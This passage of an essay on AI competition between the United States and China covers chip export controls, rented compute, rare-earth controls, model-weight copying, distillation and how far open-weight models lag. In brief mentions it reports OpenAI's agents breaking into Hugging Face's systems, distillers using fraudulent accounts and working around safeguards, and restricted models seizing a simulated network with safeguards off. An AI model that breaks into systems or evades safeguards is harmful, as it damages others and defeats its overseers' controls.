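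Much of the smuggling seems to go through South-East Asia. Juniewicz (2026), in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Trade records rarely match exactly, but this gap is very large. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, found that Chinese universities had probably obtained restricted chips, and traced the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer that American officials were already examining.

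### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can also use rented chips in foreign data centres over the internet. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that renting supplied about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026. Rented chips sit in larger clusters than most Chinese-made ones, so they made up about a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected renting to supply 24 per cent of China's compute by the end of 2026 and 31 per cent a year later, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. These estimates are uncertain, and ChinaTalk's own figure in April was more than a third.

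BIS restricted the rental of advanced chips with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send these chips to any foreign data centre that they know will give Chinese companies a significant amount of compute. Data centres that already provide such access have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American.

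BIS defines a significant amount by total processing performance, a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The limit is 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to linked data centres as a group, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading one cluster over several buildings.

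ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule firmly. Jensen Huang, who lobbied for the H200 sales as head of Nvidia, resigned in November, and ChinaTalk reports that Trump then pressured the board into taking him back. The rule also doesn't clearly apply to data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company might still be able to rent chips in Virginia.

### Chinese chips

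China's own factories are still far from replacing foreign chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That share could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who favours strict controls, says that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that a Huawei chip released in 2026 was still weaker than the H100. He also cites an estimate that compares Huawei with the whole United States rather than Nvidia alone, and puts Huawei's output of advanced compute at 1 to 2 per cent of the American total in 2026.

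### Rare earths, gallium and germanium

China has a chokepoint of its own in the metals that go into magnets, chips and weapons. Most of the 17 rare earth metals are not especially rare in the ground, but China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's supply. It also produces most of the world's gallium, a by-product of aluminium refining, and much of the world's germanium, which comes mainly from zinc ores.

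In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, soon after the Americans tightened their chip controls. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. That October it added five more and claimed authority over foreign products that contained Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does with chips that foreign factories make using American technology.

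Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in South Korea at the end of October 2025. China suspended the October controls for a year and paused the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. BIS (2025) suspended, until 9 November 2026, a rule that extended its export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies. Controlling these metals had helped China win a concession on technology exports.

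When the year ended, China renewed the pause for only two months. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reports that the October rare-earth controls are now on hold until 10 January 2027. The ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony is on hold until 27 January, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Exporters of these three metals still need licences, and China still forbids sales for American military use. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that the April 2025 licensing rules also remain in force. They cover dysprosium and terbium, which strengthen the magnets in electric cars and missiles.

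China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after BIS issued the rule on renting access to advanced chips, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). But a week later it extended the pause on its export restrictions for gallium and germanium. Cutting off these metals would hurt American manufacturers, but it would also give every buyer a reason to pay for refineries outside China.

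### The case for and against chip controls

Supporters of the controls argue that the best AI needs enormous amounts of compute and that China can't make enough by itself. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts America's advantage in AI computing power at about 16 to 1. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the rule on renting "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. ChinaTalk estimates that the rule could add six months to the American lead if BIS enforces it.

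The Indian Express also describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models which suggest that their developers trained them on Blackwell chips. Nvidia is not allowed to sell these chips to China, so the developers must have rented or smuggled them. This shows that the developers depend on American chips, but also that the controls have not fully kept these chips from them.

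Opponents argue that the controls push China to make its own chips and to manage with fewer. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (Hugging Face, 2025) notes that Chinese chip production sped up as the controls tightened, and suggests that scarcity led Chinese developers to find more efficient methods, which they then published. BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, describes developers saving compute by accepting slightly less accurate calculations. Kyle Chan, a specialist on Chinese industry, told Congress in April 2026 that limited compute is one reason China concentrates on efficiency and on putting AI to use.

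The argument about efficiency is persuasive, since people who are short of something usually learn to waste less of it. The argument about production is weaker, because China would probably be building a chip industry whatever the Americans did. It made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal in 2015, seven years before the controls, and in 2026 it turned away H200s that it could have bought. The controls do give Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy Chinese chips.

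Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares a policy of trading chip sales for other concessions with one of strict enforcement, and predicts something in between. US policy has been in between so far. In 2026 the government approved H200 sales in January and restricted renting in November.

### Where chips differ from tin

Chips are manufactured, so a country without them can try to make its own, as France did with saltpetre. Making chips is much harder, though, because it requires machines that only one company knows how to build and a great deal of tacit knowledge to run them.

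Chips also lose their value quickly. A Bronze Age king could store tin for decades and melt down old swords when supplies ran short. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* points out that the H200 was already two generations behind Nvidia's best chips in November 2026. This helps whoever controls the supply, because smugglers have to keep taking risks to replace obsolete chips.

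Chips can be used remotely, unlike the tin that a smith needed in his workshop. An engineer in Shenzhen can use a chip in Malaysia, so officials who want to stop him have to check who a data centre's customers are, which is harder than inspecting shipments. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that these foreign data centres also give Chinese models a platform from which to spread, which is another problem for the United States.

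The biggest difference from tin is that the compute needed for any given ability keeps falling. Ten tonnes of bronze took about a tonne of tin in every century, but AI researchers keep finding better training methods and better data. If efficiency improves by a factor of $g$ each year, a run that needs $C_0$ operations today will need

$$C(t)=\frac{C_0}{g^{\,t}}$$

after $t$ years. With a threefold improvement each year, matching the result of a $10^{26}$-operation run takes a ninth as many operations after two years. With a sixfold improvement, it takes a thirty-sixth.

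| Training run | Operations | H100s needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Today | $10^{26}$ | 29,000 |
| Same ability in two years, threefold improvement a year | $1.1\times10^{25}$ | 3,200 |
| Same ability in two years, sixfold improvement a year | $2.8\times10^{24}$ | 800 |

Estimates of the true rate vary. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold improvement a year, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 5.3. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold in January 2025, and some later estimates are sixfold or more. The rate is hard to measure because researchers have to separate the effect of better methods from that of better data and bigger budgets, and because some methods help large runs much more than small ones.

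At the higher rate, a fixed legal limit soon becomes too loose. The 800 H100s in the last row are slightly more than the 760 that a foreign data centre can rent to Chinese companies without a licence. If neither the limit nor the sixfold rate changes, a Chinese company could legally reproduce a $10^{26}$-operation run in 2028 by running for 106 days instead of 100.

The best models can still take a great deal of compute to train, because the developers with the most chips use the better methods too. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. If it grows fourfold a year from $10^{26}$ operations, the largest run in two years will take $1.6\times10^{27}$ operations, or about 460,000 H100s for 100 days. If efficiency also improves threefold a year, matching today's run will by then take only 1/144 of that compute.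 Chip controls can therefore keep a rival from the newest abilities for a while, but they are much less effective at keeping it from abilities that are two years old.

The same growth rates help explain why a 16-fold advantage in compute has not given the United States a longer lead. Fourfold growth in compute and threefold growth in efficiency together give a 12-fold gain a year, so a 16-fold gap equals about 13 months of growth. 80,000 Hours puts the actual gap between the best American and Chinese models at about six and a half months. The actual gap may be smaller partly because the 16-fold figure compares whole countries, while American compute is split among several rival companies that also need much of it to serve their customers. Chinese developers also learn from American models.

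## AI models as goods that can be copied

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights. If someone copies the file, the original owner still has all of it, and the same model can be in Malaysia and Virginia at once. Economists call goods like this non-rival. Chips are rival goods because each one can only be in one place. Tin was also rival, since once one smith had melted down an ingot, no other smith could use it.

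Copying a model costs almost nothing. The largest models that developers describe publicly have around a trillion parameters, the individual numbers in the file. Suppose a model has 1.05 trillion and each takes up one byte, or eight bits. The file is then about 1.05 terabytes, and a link that carries 10 gigabits a second moves it in

$$\frac{1.05\times10^{12}\times 8}{10^{10}}=840\text{ seconds}$$

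or 14 minutes. It would fit on a disk that costs a hundred dollars or so. Training such a model could easily take tens of thousands of chips for months.

### What the file contains

Krum's Bulgars captured 36 siphons for Greek fire but lacked the skill to operate them, and no source records that they ever used one. Someone who copies an AI model's weights also gets the skill, because training stores it in the weights.

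A new owner needs little help to run a copied AI model. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, downloaded the model's weights, which the Chinese company Z.ai had published in June. CAISI staff ran the model on their own cloud servers with the settings Z.ai recommended and reproduced the scores Z.ai had reported on two tests.

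They still needed good chips, including Nvidia's H200. Each H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the 1.05-terabyte model would nearly fill eight of them. A server with eight costs a few hundred thousand dollars. Two owners of the same file can therefore run very different numbers of copies. If each copy needs eight chips, an owner with 160,000 chips can run 20,000 copies at once, while one with 10,000 can run 1,250.

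The file also leaves out most of what its makers know about building the next model, such as how they prepared the data and which experiments failed. Anyone who relies on copying will stay behind the makers, unless the copied model is good enough at research to help them catch up.

### Publication and rediscovery

AI researchers have openly published many of their most valuable ideas. In 2012 a team at the University of Toronto published an image-recognition network that clearly beat earlier ones, and said that faster chips and bigger datasets would improve it further. Other researchers later measured how steadily models improve with more computing power, as Pruet and colleagues recount. Anyone who read these papers knew what to build and roughly how much improvement to expect from a given amount of spending.

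The leading American companies now disclose less, but rivals often work out what they withhold. DeepSeek followed OpenAI's o1 with its own reasoning model, R1. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that R1 was 130 days behind the first closed model (one whose owner keeps the weights private) to reach the same score.

The top companies are even closer to one another. Between 5 February and 5 March 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released four models that scored between 155.3 and 156.6 on Epoch AI's general index of ability. The three companies' researchers read the same papers and sometimes change employers, so these were not fully independent discoveries. But it is hard to see how any of the companies could have kept the others from reaching that level.

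### Open-weight release

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up control of the model, because no one can recall the copies that others have downloaded. The Han court, by contrast, restored its iron monopoly three years after abolishing it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) makes the same point about published weights in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, adding that users can remove a model's safeguards and run it where no one can monitor them. AISI also lists benefits of publishing weights, such as keeping data private and adapting a model to a particular job.

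Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the leading American laboratories do not publish even their older models, partly because they fear that rivals would train on them. Any company with servers can sell access to a published model, and competition between these companies pushes the price towards the cost of computing. When AISI ran a long hacking test, each attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 at advertised prices.

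Open release can also help the weaker side in a fight. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

### Distillation

A company that keeps its weights private still sells the model's answers, and a rival can train its own model on them, which is called distillation. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling someone else's model without permission.

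Anthropic has made the most detailed accusations. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September it was accusing at least seven Chinese laboratories, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone.

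Anthropic counted these exchanges itself, and it competes with the companies it accuses. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a rival's model gained from them. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of two American models. Nobody has proved this, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios.

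China has publicly rejected the accusations and threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them to contain Chinese developers. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports this and raises the objection that American companies trained their own models on pirated books and web articles. It also cites a South China Morning Post claim that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, so this differs from using fake accounts, but it would still show that American developers learn from Chinese models too.

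In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* that new defences seemed to have cut the amount of data distillers harvested by 90 to 99 per cent. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company turned away significant revenue to do this. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that Anthropic expects the contest with distillers to continue indefinitely and had not yet seen a very sophisticated, persistent attempt to get round the defences. The reduction was therefore measured against distillers who had hardly begun to adapt.

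If Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, their models should fall further behind as defences against it spread. The gap showed no sign of widening by early December. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the closed models when its weights came out, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November, was 64 days behind. But it is too early to tell, because developers may train on data they gathered months before. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the gap could grow to nine months, though it also reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny depending on distillation. Those laboratories are also losing access to rented chips, so a wider gap would not show whether the lost chips or the lost distillation had caused it.

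### Theft and leaks

Someone who steals the weights gets the whole model instead of an imitation. The best-known cases so far were leaks by people who already had access. In March 2023 somebody posted Meta's first LLaMA model on a public forum about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked an older model. Neither model was among the most capable of its time.

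Model weights may be stolen more often than known cases suggest. Unlike a merchant who lost a donkey-load of tin, a company whose weights have been copied still has them and may never find out.

Companies can slow a thief by limiting how fast data leaves the servers that hold the weights. At 10 megabits a second, the 1.05-terabyte file would take almost ten days to copy instead of 14 minutes, which gives security staff time to notice. Anthropic introduced such limits in 2025. These limits don't stop distillation, because it uses the model's answers, which the company has to send to paying customers.

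### How far behind the copies are

Anyone can test an open-weight model against closed ones, so there are many estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January, or 8 points on its index. Scores for individual models are rough. The error range for Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model that April, was 148 to 159 points, which included the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same week.

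In July, AISI tested the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so open-weight models had been catching up.

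That trend may not have lasted. In October, Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. The two institutes used different tests, so their results do not prove that the gap grew.

CAISI has tended to find longer lags in general ability. In May, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. Two months later, its testers judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

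| Tester and date | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tests in five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tests | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all tests | About 6 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

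Raschka's two figures differ because the lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. If developers published one every 100 days and each was 64 days behind at release, the average lag would be 64 + 50 = 114 days. Studies that measure the lag only on release days therefore make open-weight models look more up to date than they usually are. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

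The choice of test matters at least as much. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. One possible reason is that developers train, deliberately or not, on material resembling the public tests. CAISI's results fit this pattern. On a well-known public programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent against 90 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted. On CAISI's unpublished programming test, the scores were 42 and 80. The unpublished test may be harder, but GLM-5.2 also did significantly worse on it than Claude Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had ranked GLM-5.2 above the newer Opus 4.7.

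The lag also depends on the task. Kimi K3 came first in a ranking of models that write the visible parts of websites, but solved only about 39 per cent of a set of very hard mathematics problems, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. The older abilities are enough for many customers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion.

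### Selling use without giving possession

The East India Company could refuse to sell France saltpetre, but it couldn't stop the French from using what they had already bought. An AI company can cut off existing customers, because the model runs on servers the company controls and customers send requests over the internet and receive only the answers. The company can refuse a request, ban a customer or withdraw the model.

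Anthropic and OpenAI both limited who could use their models' hacking abilities in 2026. In April, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. In September, OpenAI released a public version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses advanced hacking requests, and kept the full hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

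AISI said Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April, were among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. If the lag of four to seven months still applied, open-weight models would have matched them between August and November, though AISI warned that its results could not be used to predict this. Barry's estimate suggests the restriction remained effective for about six months, since a model six to seven months behind in mid-October would at best have just reached that spring's level.

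Restricting the models may also have made them harder to copy. Anthropic claims that Z.ai tried to distil hacking ability from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most advanced public model, and switched to an older Claude model when the safeguards spoiled the results. Only Anthropic can check that claim, but it is consistent with the lag.

By December the restricted models were further ahead. AISI had built a simulated company network with much stronger defences than its earlier ones. With their safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) also reports that no human defenders were on duty and that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

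Restricting a model does not keep any particular ability scarce for long, but it can keep the owner several months ahead. How much that helps depends on what people do with the time. If a bank uses a restricted model to find and repair its weaknesses, a criminal who gets an equal model six months later will find fewer of them. If the bank does nothing, the restriction only delays the attack. Some open-weight models are already dangerous to defenders who act slowly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes into working attacks before users had received those fixes.

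### From possession to advantage

A model is of little use to an organisation that can't fit it into its work. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, argues that AI resembles electricity or the internal combustion engine more than a weapon. In his theory, how fast a military innovation spreads depends on how much money and reorganisation it requires. It spreads slowly if it changes what a force sees as its main task or threatens the force's leaders, such as the fighter pilots who run an air force. Britain's slow start with aircraft carriers fits this theory, because the Royal Navy was so good at using battleships that it first valued carriers mainly as a source of spotter planes for its battleships.

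Horowitz thought that AI from commercial companies would spread quickly and leave early users with little advantage. He expected a longer lead if the most useful systems came from purely military research, or if only the richest could afford the computing power. Both forecasts look partly right. Open-weight models have spread within months, but a few companies still hold most of the chips needed to run many copies. His theory may fit today's more general agents less well, because he was writing about systems built for single, narrow tasks.

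In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue that followers do not catch up automatically. They study general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses almost everywhere and depend on changes in other technologies. For example, factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came only after they rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor.

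Armed forces took decades to adopt electricity in radios, searchlights, submarines and gun-aiming systems, and they relied on civilian engineers and factories to do it. Russia was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904, but its electrical industry was weak. It took until 1930 to produce as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910. Ding and Dafoe conclude that a general-purpose technology favours countries with a strong civilian industry in it, regardless of which country has the first good device. On this view, a country that downloads the best open-weight model but has a weak AI industry is in a similar position to Russia in 1904.

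Figures on the use of AI give this argument some support. Pruet and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that one person in ten worldwide was using large AI models, only a few years after they became widely available. Turning individual use into national power has been harder. Pruet and colleagues also estimated that the AI chips in the United States could produce several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written. Yet they thought this capacity had not changed the foundations of national power, either because AI was not capable enough or because people had not yet found the right methods. They suggested that people may be using AI the way the first factory owners to adopt electricity used it, simply to replace what they had before.

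The best reply is that AI may be able to do some of the adapting itself. An AI agent can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, or teach the staff to use it, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. In AISI's test on the hardened network, the agents were given only a goal and built or repaired the tools they needed. If agents can do the same in ordinary offices, adoption could be much faster than it was with electricity.

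Agents can't give themselves a budget, access to secret files or the authority to overrule a general who prefers the old methods. After the break-in at Hugging Face, their owners have good reason to grant such powers slowly. If agents did make adoption easy, they would do so for anyone with a copy. A follower could then put each new open-weight model to use almost as soon as it came out, limited mainly by a shortage of chips.
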